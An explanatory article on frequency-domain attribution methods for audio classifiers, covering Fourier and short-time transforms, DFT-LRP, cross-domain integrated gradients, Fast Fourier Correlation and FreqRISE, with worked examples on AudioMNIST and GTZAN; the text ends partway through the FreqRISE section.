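# Whether frequency-domain features give interpretable explanations of audio classifiers

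## Audio classifiers, Fourier transforms and what an explanation must do

An audio classifier takes in a sound recording and outputs a label, such as the digit a person spoke, the speaker's sex or the genre of a piece of music. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose learned weights do not directly show why a recording received its label. Explanation methods try to show this by scoring parts of the input according to how much each contributed to the output. A digital recording consists of thousands of amplitude readings (samples) per second, and nobody can interpret a single sample on its own. Several research groups have therefore scored frequencies instead, which engineers, phoneticians and musicians already use to describe sound.

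Some audio classifiers take a recording as a waveform, the raw samples, while others take a spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency in which each cell holds the strength of one frequency at one moment. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes spectrograms as the dominant input for deep learning on audio, with direct waveform analysis among the most prominent alternatives. The argument for waveforms, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026), is that they keep all the information in the signal, including fine timing that a spectrogram can blur or lose. However, using waveforms does not reliably improve accuracy. In *SincDPNet* (2026), a benchmark on recognising bathroom activities by sound, the waveform network SincNet reached a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights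 all classes equally) of 0.712. A network fed compact summaries of the spectrum reached 0.705, and two other waveform networks reached 0.639 and 0.612.

The difference between spectrogram and waveform models matters more for explanation. Each input feature of a spectrogram model has a frequency and a time, so its importance score can be read in those terms. The inputs to a waveform model have a time but no frequency, so anyone who wants frequency scores must first apply a transform.

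### From samples to frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites N samples x₀ to x_{N−1} as N complex coefficients, one for each frequency:

$$y_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad k = 0,\dots,N-1$$

Because e^{−iθ} equals cos θ − i sin θ, the coefficient y_k measures how closely the recording matches a cosine and a sine that complete exactly k cycles over its length. The inverse transform adds these waves together again and recovers every sample:

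$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} y_k\, e^{2\pi i kn/N}$$

Conventions differ on how to divide the scaling factor between the discrete Fourier transform and its inverse. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) splits it evenly. Under any convention, applying the transform and then its inverse recovers the original signal, so the pair can be placed in front of a trained waveform model without changing its output.

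The magnitude of each complex coefficient is the strength of that frequency in the recording. Its angle, called the phase, is the point in the cycle at which the wave starts. Delaying a steady tone by a quarter of a cycle shifts its phase by 90 degrees but does not change its magnitude.

Each value of k is called a bin and stands for a frequency of k·f/N hertz, where f is the sampling rate. Neighbouring bins are f/N hertz apart, or one divided by the duration in seconds, so one second of sound has bins 1 Hz apart and a thirty-second clip has bins 1/30 Hz apart. For real-valued signals such as sound, the upper half of the coefficients mirrors the lower half, so a recording of 8,000 samples at 8,000 samples per second has 4,001 distinct bins, from 0 to 4,000 Hz. A tone that completes a whole number of cycles in the recording appears in only one of these bins, while any other tone spreads over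 several, which is called leakage.

A single DFT over a whole recording has no time axis. The timing is still there, but the phases hold it in a form that nobody can read by eye. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) restores a visible time axis by cutting the recording into short frames and transforming each one:

$$Y_{m,k} = \sum_{n=0}^{L-1} w_n\, x_{n+mH}\, e^{-2\pi i kn/L}$$

In this formula, m is the frame index, L is the frame length, H is the step from one frame to the next, and w is the window, a weighting that usually fades towards zero at the frame's edges. McLoughlin and colleagues give a typical frame length of 10 to 30 milliseconds, often with half of each frame overlapping the next. The magnitudes |Y_{m,k}| form the spectrogram, which omits the phases. Short frames locate events precisely but have widely spaced bins. For example, at 8,000 samples per second, a frame of 455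 samples lasts 57 milliseconds and its bins are 17.6 Hz apart.

Many classifiers compress the frequency axis further with the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch:

$$\text{mel}(f) = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

The step from 200 to 300 Hz covers about 119 mels, while the step from 3,000 to 3,100 Hz covers only about 30. A bank of triangular filters, evenly spaced in mels, sums neighbouring frequency bins, keeping fine detail at low frequencies and grouping high frequencies into broad bands. Taking the logarithm then brings the values closer to perceived loudness. Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues (2023), in *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification*, used this method to reduce one second of city noise to 64 mel bands by 20 frames. The summing limits explanations, because identifying a band as relevant does not show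 which frequencies inside it mattered.

McLoughlin and colleagues warn against treating spectrograms like photographs, although the two look similar. A cat moved to another corner of a photograph is still a cat, but a pattern moved up the frequency axis of a spectrogram can turn into a different sound. Overlapping objects in a photograph hide one another, while overlapping sounds add together, so one bright cell may contain energy from a voice, a fan and a passing car. People reading a map of scores over a spectrogram therefore can't rely on some of the habits they formed on images.

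### Attribution, and why single samples fail

An attribution, or relevance, is a score for how much one input feature contributed to a model's output for one input. The score is positive if the feature pushed the output towards the label in question and negative if it pushed the output away. Many methods also make the scores add up to the output, or to the difference between that output and the output for a baseline such as silence. The scores form an attribution map when drawn over the input. Each map describes one model and one recording, so the same bin may have high relevance for one speaker and none for the next. Most explanation methods for audio still work at this level, according to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), which contrasts them with attempts to describe what hidden neurons encode.

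A small example shows the weakness of scores on samples. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a network by hand to distinguish sinusoids with frequencies scattered around 1 Hz from those scattered around 4 Hz, with varying starting phases. The network has two filters, one that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passes frequencies above. It sets negative values in each filter's output to zero, then averages the result over time. For a sinusoid of amplitude a that a filter scales by b, this average is ab/π. A 1 Hz input passes mainly through the low filter and a 4 Hz input mainly through the high one, and the larger average decides the class. Because the network's workings are fully known, any explanation of it can be checked against them.

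Kechris and colleagues then applied integrated gradients, an attribution method that sums a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the real input. The map over time has evenly spaced peaks for both classes. This is because, with silence as the baseline, a sample's score is its value multiplied by an average slope of the output, and in this network both repeat with the tone. A viewer has to infer from the spacing of the peaks that frequency matters. Shifting the tone by half a cycle moves the peaks but doesn't change the label. The map over frequency has one peak, at 1 Hz for the slow input and 4 Hz for the fast one, and its height equals the network's whole output, ab/π.

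The example favours frequency attributions because its network consists of frequency filters. A network that detected the moment of a click would reverse the result, since a click spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies but occupies a single point in time. Vielhaben and colleagues note that the time domain may suit signals whose characteristic features are brief. The case for frequency attributions therefore depends on the signal. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) write in *FreqRISE* that classes that differ in frequency content carry information that is neither localised nor sparse in time, so a map over time will spread it out.

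Real recordings show the same smearing. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) trained a network on raw waveforms to recognise a speaker's sex, then plotted the relevance of each sample in a recording of a man saying "zero". Relevance was zero in the silent stretches and high mainly at samples of large amplitude. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which property of the voice the network used to recognise the speaker's sex.

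### Three demands on an explanation

Someone who calls a frequency map interpretable may mean that people can read it, that it accurately describes the model, or that it helps people do a task. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

An explanation is readable if a person can correctly say what it shows. Correctness matters because people may interpret a neat peak confidently whether or not their interpretation is right. Explanations can also use formats other than frequency. The team that created AudioMNIST, a dataset of spoken digits, later proposed heatmaps that people listen to.

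An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model uses to make its prediction. Researchers usually test this without human readers, by removing the highest-scoring features and measuring how fast the model's confidence in the true label falls.

An explanation is useful if it lets someone predict what the model will do with a new recording, or correct the model when it goes wrong. An engineer who learns that a classifier relies on electrical hum should be able to predict what happens when a filter removes the hum.

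Suppose a network has learned to label speakers as men because the men in its training data were recorded in a room with a 50 Hz hum. An explanation method that returns the loudest frequencies of each recording might show a clean peak at 120 Hz, with smaller peaks at 240 and 360 Hz. Anyone who knows about voices would recognise these as a man's pitch and its overtones. This explanation is readable but unfaithful, because the network's label would change if the hum were removed but not if those peaks were.

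Suppose a genre classifier receives ten seconds of music, and a flawless method assigns relevance scores to 9,000 frequency bins spaced a tenth of a hertz apart. Some scores are positive and some negative, with no visible pattern. Deleting the bins in order of their scores would lower the model's confidence at least as fast as deleting them in any other order. The explanation would be faithful, but no listener could tell from it whether the classifier relied on the bass, the drums or the tape hiss.

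Becker and colleagues found something similar with their waveform network for digits. Setting the 1% of samples with the highest relevance to zero cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 77%. Zeroing the same share of the loudest samples cut it to 85%, and zeroing a random 1% cut it to 92%. The relevance scores did reflect what the network used, but Becker and colleagues could only suggest, as a possibility for later study, that the network followed the overall shape of the sound's loudness.

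A map can be readable and faithful and still not explain how the model decides. If a model that recognises a speaker's sex depends on the range from 85 to 255 Hz, it may respond to the position of the strongest peak or only to the amount of energy below 160 Hz. These two rules give the same answer on ordinary recordings but different answers when a telephone line has removed the low frequencies, and the relevance scores alone may not show which rule the model follows. Kechris and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own method. Their benchmarks measure faithfulness under fixed protocols, not how much a given choice of domain helps a practitioner, and a badly chosen domain produces maps that look clean but mislead.

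### AudioMNIST and GTZAN

Much of the evidence on frequency attributions comes from AudioMNIST, which Becker and colleagues recorded as a simple test bed for audio models and explanation methods. Sixty people, 12 women and 48 men, each spoke the English digits from zero to nine 50 times in quiet offices. Becker and colleagues report the resulting total of 30,000 recordings. Vielhaben and colleagues write 3,000, but their breakdown by digit, repetition and speaker also multiplies to 30,000. The usual preparation reduces the sampling rate from 48,000 to 8,000 samples per second, which discards everything above 4,000 Hz, and then pads each recording with silence to 8,000 samples. Each file therefore lasts one second, and its Fourier transform has bins 1 Hz apart.

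The dataset offers two tasks, recognising the digit and recognising the speaker's sex. The digit depends on which frequencies occur and in what order. Recognising sex should depend largely on the fundamental, the lowest frequency of a periodic sound, and on its integer multiples, the harmonics. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a range of 85 to 155 Hz for the male fundamental and 165 to 255 Hz for the female. Researchers can compare a map against these ranges, but the ranges also make a map with a peak at 120 Hz look right before anyone has tested it. The small number of speakers is a weakness. To balance the sexes, Becker and colleagues kept only 24 people and tested on six at a time. Their waveform network had a mean accuracy of 91.7% with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points, largely because it repeatedly misclassified one speaker.

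GTZAN, a collection from 2002, contains 1,000 half-minute excerpts of music in ten genres. By 2013 it was the most widely used public dataset in genre recognition research, although few of its users had listened to it. *The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) identified most of the excerpts and found 50 exact repetitions, 21 further repetitions of the same recording, 93 wrong labels and some distorted clips. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley.

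When the same artists appear in the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognising a singer or the sound of a particular studio. A faithful frequency map would then highlight traits of that singer or studio as if they were traits of the genre. Sturm estimated that a perfect classifier would agree with GTZAN's labels only about 94.5% of the time, so a network that scores higher may have learned some of the labelling errors. He advised researchers to keep using the collection, as long as they take its contents into account.

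## Carrying relevance from samples to frequencies

To score frequencies in a model that takes in samples, Vielhaben and colleagues build an equivalent network whose inputs are frequencies. Let f be the trained network, x the recording and T an invertible transform such as the discrete Fourier transform. Because T⁻¹ undoes T,

$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big)$$

The right-hand side contains a second network, f∘T⁻¹, whose input is the spectrum y = T(x) and whose first layer turns y back into samples. It has the same learned weights as f and gives the same output as f for every recording, so it needs no retraining. Vielhaben and colleagues, who published the method in *Pattern Recognition* in 2024, call the added transform and its inverse a virtual inspection layer.

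Any method that scores a network's inputs can now score frequencies. Researchers can also use the layer to compare a waveform network with one trained on spectra, since both then have relevance on the same frequency axis. The pair of transforms can also sit between two hidden layers, if the hidden features are easier to interpret after a transform. *CENDRe* (2026), a method for extracting concepts from time-series models, also inserts a transform and its inverse, but only for attribution, leaving the model's computation unchanged.

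### Relevance through the inverse Fourier transform

Vielhaben and colleagues combine the layer with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and call the result DFT-LRP. LRP starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues until it reaches the input. The rule for one layer is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

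where R_j is the relevance of unit j and z_ij is the amount that the lower unit i contributed to it. In the simplest version, LRP-0, this amount is the lower unit's value times the connecting weight. If a unit with relevance 4 received 6 from one neighbour and 2 from another, it passes 3 to the first and 1 to the second. The fractions for each unit add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

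Suppose LRP has already reached the samples and given each one a relevance R_n. One layer remains, the inverse Fourier transform. For a real-valued recording it reads

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[\mathrm{Re}(y_k)\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N} - \mathrm{Im}(y_k)\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}\right]$$

because the imaginary terms of mirrored coefficients cancel. This is an ordinary linear layer. Its inputs are the real and imaginary parts of the coefficients, and its weights are fixed cosines and sines. Treating the two parts as separate inputs keeps every relevance score a real number. Their contributions to sample n are

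$$z_{k,\mathrm{Re},n} = \frac{\mathrm{Re}(y_k)}{\sqrt N}\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N}, \qquad z_{k,\mathrm{Im},n} = -\frac{\mathrm{Im}(y_k)}{\sqrt N}\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}$$

For each sample, the contributions of all the coefficients add up to x_n, which is therefore the denominator in the LRP rule. Applying the rule gives

$$R_{k,\mathrm{Re}} = \frac{\mathrm{Re}(y_k)}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N}\,\frac{R_n}{x_n}, \qquad R_{k,\mathrm{Im}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Im}(y_k)}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}\,\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

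The relevance of bin k is the sum of the two. Writing the coefficient in terms of its magnitude r_k and phase φ_k, so that Re(y_k) = r_k cos φ_k and Im(y_k) = r_k sin φ_k, and using cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ = cos(θ + φ), the sum becomes

$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

In the 2023 preprint, this formula has a minus sign before φ_k and lacks the factor 1/√N, but the preprint's inverse transform includes the factor, and its separate expressions for the real and imaginary parts lead to a plus sign. The mistake probably affects only the printed formula. In a test on synthetic sinusoids with random phases, LRP located the informative frequencies exactly as well as integrated gradients, which Vielhaben and colleagues computed by attaching the inverse transform to the network. LRP would almost certainly not have matched integrated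 gradients if the phases had been reversed.

Conservation follows by adding the formula over all bins and swapping the order of the sums:

$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_k r_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}+\varphi_k\right)\right] = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n}\,x_n = \sum_n R_n$$

The bracket is the inverse transform again, so it equals x_n. The proof assumes that a sample with the value zero has zero relevance, and Vielhaben and colleagues set the resulting 0/0 to 0. Common LRP rules meet this condition because they make R_n a multiple of x_n. If a rule gave relevance to samples with the value zero, that relevance would be lost in the conversion to frequencies. In practice, programs also add a small constant to x_n to avoid dividing by nearly zero, so relevance is only approximately conserved.

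For real-valued sound, bins k and N − k always have equal relevance, just as they have equal magnitude. Plots usually show only the lower half of the spectrum, so the relevance of every bin except bin 0 and, when N is even, bin N/2 must be doubled to keep the total relevance right.

A shorter form makes the formula easier to understand. Let c_n = R_n/x_n, and let C_k be the Fourier transform of the sequence c. Then

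$$R_k = \mathrm{Re}\left(y_k\,\overline{C_k}\right)$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. A frequency has high relevance when it is strong in the recording, strong in c, and in step between the two. If the two are half a cycle apart, the relevance is negative. If they are a quarter of a cycle apart, it is zero, however loud the frequency is, so the score depends on phase as well as magnitude.

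The formula needs only the recording and its sample relevances. DFT-LRP therefore takes little compute, because the network doesn't have to be run again. For the same reason, the frequency map contains no information about the model beyond what is in the sample map, and any errors in the sample relevances carry over to it.

### A four-sample example

Four samples are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Take the recording x = (5, 1, −1, −1) and a linear model with weights w = (1, 2, 0, −1). Its output is

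$$f(x) = 5\cdot1 + 1\cdot2 + (-1)\cdot0 + (-1)\cdot(-1) = 8$$

With N = 4, the factor 1/√N is ½, and the Fourier coefficients are y₀ = 2, y₁ = 3 − i, y₂ = 2 and y₃ = 3 + i. Bin 0 is a constant offset, and bin 2 alternates in sign from sample to sample. Bins 1 and 3 have conjugate coefficients and together form a wave that completes one cycle over the four samples.

LRP gives each sample the relevance w_n x_n, so the four samples get 5, 2, 0 and 1. It then splits each sample's relevance among the bins in proportion to what each bin contributed to the sample's value. Sample 0 has the value 5, made up of 1, 1.5, 1 and 1.5 from bins 0 to 3. Its relevance is also 5, so it splits into the same amounts. Sample 1 has the value 1, made up of 1, 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so its relevance of 2 splits into 2, 1, −2 and 1.

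| Sample | Value | Relevance | To bin 0 | To bin 1 | To bin 2 | To bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The frequency scores 2, 3, 0 and 3 add up to the output, 8. Bin 2 is as strong in the recording as bin 0 but has no relevance, because the weights have no component at that frequency.

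Gradient times input gives the same scores as LRP. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. Raising the real part of y₁ by one unit changes the output by ½(w₀ − w₂) = 0.5, and raising the imaginary part by one unit changes it by −½(w₁ − w₃) = −1.5. Multiplying these slopes by the actual values and adding the products gives 3 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1.5) = 3, which is the LRP score for bin 1. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slopes along its path from the baseline. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so IG with silence as the baseline also gives scores of 2, 3, 0 and 3.

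With the preprint's minus sign but the factor ½ restored, the scores would be 2, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 2 instead of 8. This is because the minus sign reverses every phase, which reverses the recording in time, and the model's output for the reversed recording (5, −1, −1, 1) is 2. With the correct sign but without the factor, every score would double and the total would be 16.

The three methods no longer agree once the model is nonlinear. Suppose the model subtracts 4 from the weighted sum and sets negative results to zero, so that its output for the same recording is 4. Gradient times input still gives 2, 3, 0 and 3, which add up to twice the output. On the path from silence to the recording, the output stays at zero for the first half and rises only in the second, so the average slopes that IG uses are halved. Its scores are 1, 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which add up to 4. LRP gives either set,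 depending on whether it assigns part of the relevance to the subtracted constant. With a single unit like this one, the methods still rank the frequencies in the same order, but in a network with many such units the rankings can differ too. Vielhaben and colleagues found identical localisation scores for the three methods on a small, nearly linear network, and different deletion results on a deeper network for spoken digits.

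### Short frames and other transforms

The same derivation works for the short-time Fourier transform. To rebuild the recording, the inverse transform converts every frame back into windowed samples, adds the frames where they overlap, and divides each sample by the sum of the window weights that covered it. For sample j, this sum is W_j = Σ_m w_{j−mH}, where H is the step between frames and the window w is zero outside its frame. The reconstruction is exact for any window, provided that no W_j is zero. With r_{m,k} and φ_{m,k} for the magnitude and phase of bin k in frame m, and L for the frame length, the relevance is

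$$R_{m,k} = \frac{r_{m,k}}{L}\sum_{n=0}^{L-1}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{L}+\varphi_{m,k}\right)\frac{R_{n+mH}}{W_{n+mH}\,x_{n+mH}}$$

The divisor is L rather than √L because the short-time transform defined earlier has no scaling factor, so all the scaling is in its inverse. The preprint has the minus sign here as well.

The total over all frames and bins again equals the total over the samples. Within a single frame, the total is

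$$\sum_k R_{m,k} = \sum_{n=0}^{L-1}\frac{w_n}{W_{n+mH}}\,R_{n+mH}$$

so a frame receives a share of each sample's relevance, in proportion to the weight its window gave that sample. When frames overlap, one sample's relevance therefore spreads over several columns of the map. Vielhaben and colleagues note that the relevance in a column matches the relevance of the samples in that stretch of time only when frames do not overlap. They then recommend the rectangular window, since a window that fades to almost nothing at its edges loses information there unless a neighbouring frame covers the gap.

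Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, write the method in a form that covers any linear transform with a left inverse. If the matrix U computes the coefficients z = Ux and the matrix S recovers the recording, so that SU is the identity, then

$$R^{(z)} = z \circ \left(S^{\top}c\right), \qquad c_n = \frac{R_n}{x_n+\epsilon}$$

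where the circle means multiplication entry by entry and ε is a small constant. For complex coefficients, the real part of this product is the score. Frehr and colleagues use the formula to carry LRP into wavelet transforms, which describe a signal with short waves of different widths. The discrete wavelet transform has exactly as many coefficients as the recording has samples, and for the orthonormal kind Sᵀ equals U. A program can then apply the ordinary transform to both the recording and c and multiply the results.

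The continuous wavelet transform produces many more coefficients than there are samples, so many different inverses recover the same recording. At each frequency, the reconstruction must satisfy one equation with as many unknowns as there are wavelet scales. Frehr and colleagues choose the pseudo-inverse. Every valid inverse conserves total relevance, but different inverses can distribute it differently. For example, if a transform stores each sample twice, its inverse can average the two copies, which gives each half the relevance, or use only the first, which gives the second none. A short-time transform with overlapping frames is also redundant, so its relevance map depends partly on a resynthesis convention unrelated to the classifier. The plain Fourier transform has only one inverse, so this ambiguity doesn't arise.

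### Integrated gradients on complex coefficients

For real inputs x and a baseline x̂, integrated gradients has the formula

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 f_i'\big((1-t)\,\hat x+t\,x\big)\,(x_i-\hat x_i)\,dt$$

where f_i′ is the slope of the output with respect to input i.

Kechris and colleagues wanted to replace the samples with Fourier coefficients, which are complex numbers. An ordinary complex derivative exists only if the function has the same slope in every direction in the complex plane. A classifier's output is a real number, and a real-valued function can meet that condition only if it is constant. The formula therefore needs a different definition of the derivative for complex inputs.

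Their solution, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, treats each coefficient z_k = p_k + iq_k as two real inputs. Let g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)) be the network that takes the spectrum as its input. As t goes from 0 to 1, the coefficients move in a straight line from the baseline's spectrum ẑ to the recording's spectrum z. The score of a frequency adds the effects of its two parts:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(z) = \int_0^1\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}\frac{dp_k}{dt}+\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k}\frac{dq_k}{dt}\right)dt$$

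Kechris and colleagues then shorten the expression with the Wirtinger derivative, ∂/∂z = ½(∂/∂p − i ∂/∂q), which exists for functions like g:

$$\mathrm{IG}_k(z) = 2\int_0^1\mathrm{Re}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\,(z_k-\hat z_k)\right]dt$$

Multiplying out the bracket recovers the two-part formula, and the factor 2 cancels the ½ in the derivative. PyTorch and TensorFlow return the conjugate of this derivative, so a program has to conjugate the result. For the Fourier transform with silence as the baseline, omitting that step would reverse every phase, which is the same error as the minus sign in the DFT-LRP formula.

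The scores also satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output for the recording and the output for the baseline. By the chain rule, the sum over k of the terms under the integral is the rate at which g changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives

$$\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_k(z) = g(z)-g(\hat z) = f(x)-f(\hat x)$$

Any path between the same two endpoints gives this total, but the individual scores can change, because a different path or baseline can move relevance from one frequency to another. Kechris and colleagues use a straight path and a zero baseline throughout and list both choices as limitations.

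The method has a simple closed form for a one-filter version of the hand-built network described earlier. For a sinusoid of amplitude a that completes a whole number of cycles, with b as the filter's gain, the network's output is the average of the filtered wave's positive half over a full cycle:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{\pi} ab\,\sin\theta\,d\theta = \frac{ab}{\pi}$$

Sampling and the recording's edges change this value only slightly. Every other frequency is absent from both the recording and the silent baseline, so its factor z_k − ẑ_k and its score are both zero. The output for silence is also zero, so by completeness the one frequency present receives the whole output, ab/π. If the spectrum includes both mirrored bins, each gets half.

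The closed form holds for only one sinusoid at a time. With two sinusoids at unrelated frequencies, and a and b equal to 1 for both, the average output is 4/π², about 0.41. By symmetry each frequency gets about 0.20, whereas a single sinusoid would get 1/π, about 0.32. Adding the second sinusoid lowers the first one's score by more than a third, although neither the first sinusoid nor the filter has changed, because the two waves partly cancel before the network discards the negative values. A frequency's score in a real recording therefore depends on the other sounds present and does not measure the filter's gain.

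For the Fourier transform, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients gives the same result as ordinary IG with a virtual inspection layer. The inverse transform is linear, so a straight line between two spectra is also a straight line between two recordings, and both methods average the same gradients. Kechris and colleagues derive this equivalence in an appendix and arrive at the DFT-LRP formula with the plus sign, but their version has an extra factor of 2 and lacks 1/√N. The factor of 2 is correct only for a spectrum that keeps one bin from each mirrored pair, and even then it is wrong for the two unpaired bins. In a full spectrum, it would double the total relevance.

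Given this equivalence, the method adds most where the transform is not linear, as with the complex cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of the spectrum before transforming it back. A straight line in the cepstrum is a curved path through the space of recordings, so no reweighting of the sample scores can reproduce the result. Silence also cannot be the baseline, because the logarithm of zero is not finite.

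Working in the transformed domain also allows more specific baselines. An engineer who suspects that electrical hum affects the classifier can use the same recording with only the 50 Hz component removed as the baseline. The difference z_k − ẑ_k is then zero at every other frequency, so the whole change in the output is attributed to the hum. This comparison is narrower than one with silence and easier to check, because the engineer can play the baseline recording and run the classifier on it.

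IG approximates its integral by adding up gradients at many points along the path, which takes computing time. The cross-domain version takes more because it also has to invert the transform at each point.

### Fast Fourier Correlation

In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues score frequencies without dividing up the output. They developed their method, Fast Fourier Correlation, mainly on images and also applied it to text, brain scans and heart sounds. They prefer frequencies to pixels or samples partly because they regard zero power as a true absence of a feature.

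The method first freezes the network's weights and treats the recording as the adjustable quantity. Gradient descent changes the recording so as to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the desired one:

$$x^{(e+1)} = x^{(e)} - \eta\,\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}\big(x^{(e)}\big)$$

Liu and colleagues use five update steps with a learning rate η of 1,000, far larger than is usual in network training. They call the result the expected signal, x′. Borrowing from control theory, they assume that the original signal consists of a part useful to the network and a part that acts as noise, and that the updates strengthen the first and suppress or alter the second.

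The method then takes the Fourier transforms F and F′ of the original and the expected signal and computes a score for each frequency:

$$A_k = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}\left(F_k\,\overline{F'_k}\right)}{|F_k|} - |F_k|$$

The fraction is twice the length of the new coefficient measured along the direction of the old one. If the updates double a frequency without changing its phase, its score is three times its original magnitude, |F_k|. If they remove the frequency, its score is −|F_k|. If they leave it unchanged, its score is |F_k| rather than zero, so a loud frequency that the network does not use still gets a positive score because of its magnitude.

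For a single step, a little algebra relates this score to the attributions above. Let G_k be the contribution of frequency k to the negative of the loss, computed by gradient times input through a virtual inspection layer. Then

$$A_k = |F_k| + 2\eta\,\frac{G_k}{|F_k|}$$

The ratio G_k/|F_k| is the rate at which the loss would fall if frequency k became louder with its phase unchanged. The score therefore combines how loud a frequency is with how much making it louder would reduce the loss, and η sets the balance between the two. When η is very small, the score ranks frequencies by loudness. With a loss such as cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the right label, so confident predictions also give a ranking by loudness unless η is large. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues got better results as they raised the learning rate.

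The Fast Fourier Correlation score has the units of magnitude, and its total has no fixed relation to the output. In the four-sample model, the four bins contributed 2, 3, 0 and 3. If the loss is the negative of the output, one step of size η adds ηw to the recording. With η = 1, the scores are about 4.0, 5.1, 2.0 and 5.1, so bin 2 scores 2 although it contributes nothing. Raising η to 1,000, with the same model and recording, changes the scores to about 2,002, 1,901, 2 and 1,901, which ranks bin 0 above bins 1 and 3.

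The score can still be useful, since someone who wants to know which frequencies to amplify may prefer a rate of change to a contribution. The method is also fast. The timings that Liu and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 network work out to about 28 seconds for a one-step version and 74 minutes for IG on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. However, gradient times input took about 26 seconds, and the virtual inspection layer would turn it into frequency contributions with one extra linear layer.

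Liu and colleagues compared their method with existing ones by taking the Fourier transform of finished attribution maps. This gives a different result from the virtual inspection layer, though the two procedures look similar. In the four-sample example, the sample relevances are 5, 2, 0 and 1, and the magnitudes of their Fourier transform are about 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 2.5. The largest magnitude is at bin 0, although bin 0 contributes less than every other bin except bin 2. Bin 2 contributes nothing, but its magnitude is 1.0. The transform describes how the relevance scores vary over time, not how much each frequency contributed.

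A variant by the same group builds this step into the score. In *Fourier Feature Attribution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply the input by the gradient, take the magnitude of the product's Fourier transform and subtract the magnitude of the input's transform. But multiplying two signals mixes their frequencies. Suppose a linear model detects a pure 120 Hz tone, and the recording and the gradient are in-phase cosines at that frequency. Since cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), their product has components at 0 and 240 Hz and none at 120 Hz. After the subtraction, 120 Hz gets the lowest score, although it is the only frequency the model uses. The variant still did well in the group's deletion tests on photographs, so this example doesn't settle whether it is useful for images, but it shows that the score can't be read as a frequency's contribution to the output.

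## Finding important frequencies by removing them

Another way to find which frequencies matter to a classifier is to remove some from a recording, convert the rest back into sound, and measure how the classifier's output changes. This requires only the ability to run the model, whereas the attribution methods described so far need access to its weights or gradients.

The simplest version removes one band of frequencies at a time. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) applies it to language models that accept audio. The method divides the frequency range into bands spaced on the mel scale, sets one band's short-time Fourier coefficients to zero in every frame, and rebuilds the waveform. The band's score is the fall in the model's probability for a word fragment it had generated, or zero if the probability rises. With B bands, this takes only B runs of the model.

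Removing one band at a time can miss features that substitute for one another. Suppose a classifier labels a speaker as male if the recording has a peak at either 120 or 240 Hz. When a recording has both peaks, removing one doesn't change the label, so both get an importance score of zero even though the label depends only on them.

### FreqRISE and random masks

FreqRISE removes many frequencies at once, at random. Brüsch and colleagues adapted it from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image. Let g be the Fourier transform and M a mask that has a 1 for every frequency to keep and a 0 for every frequency to remove. The masked recording is

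$$\hat x(M) = g^{-1}\big(g(x)\circ M\big)$$

The score of frequency k for class c is the model's average output for that class over the masks that keep k. FreqRISE estimates it from N random masks:

$$R_c(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat y_c(M)\,\big|\,M_k=1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_k]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat y_c(M_n)\,M_{n,k}$$

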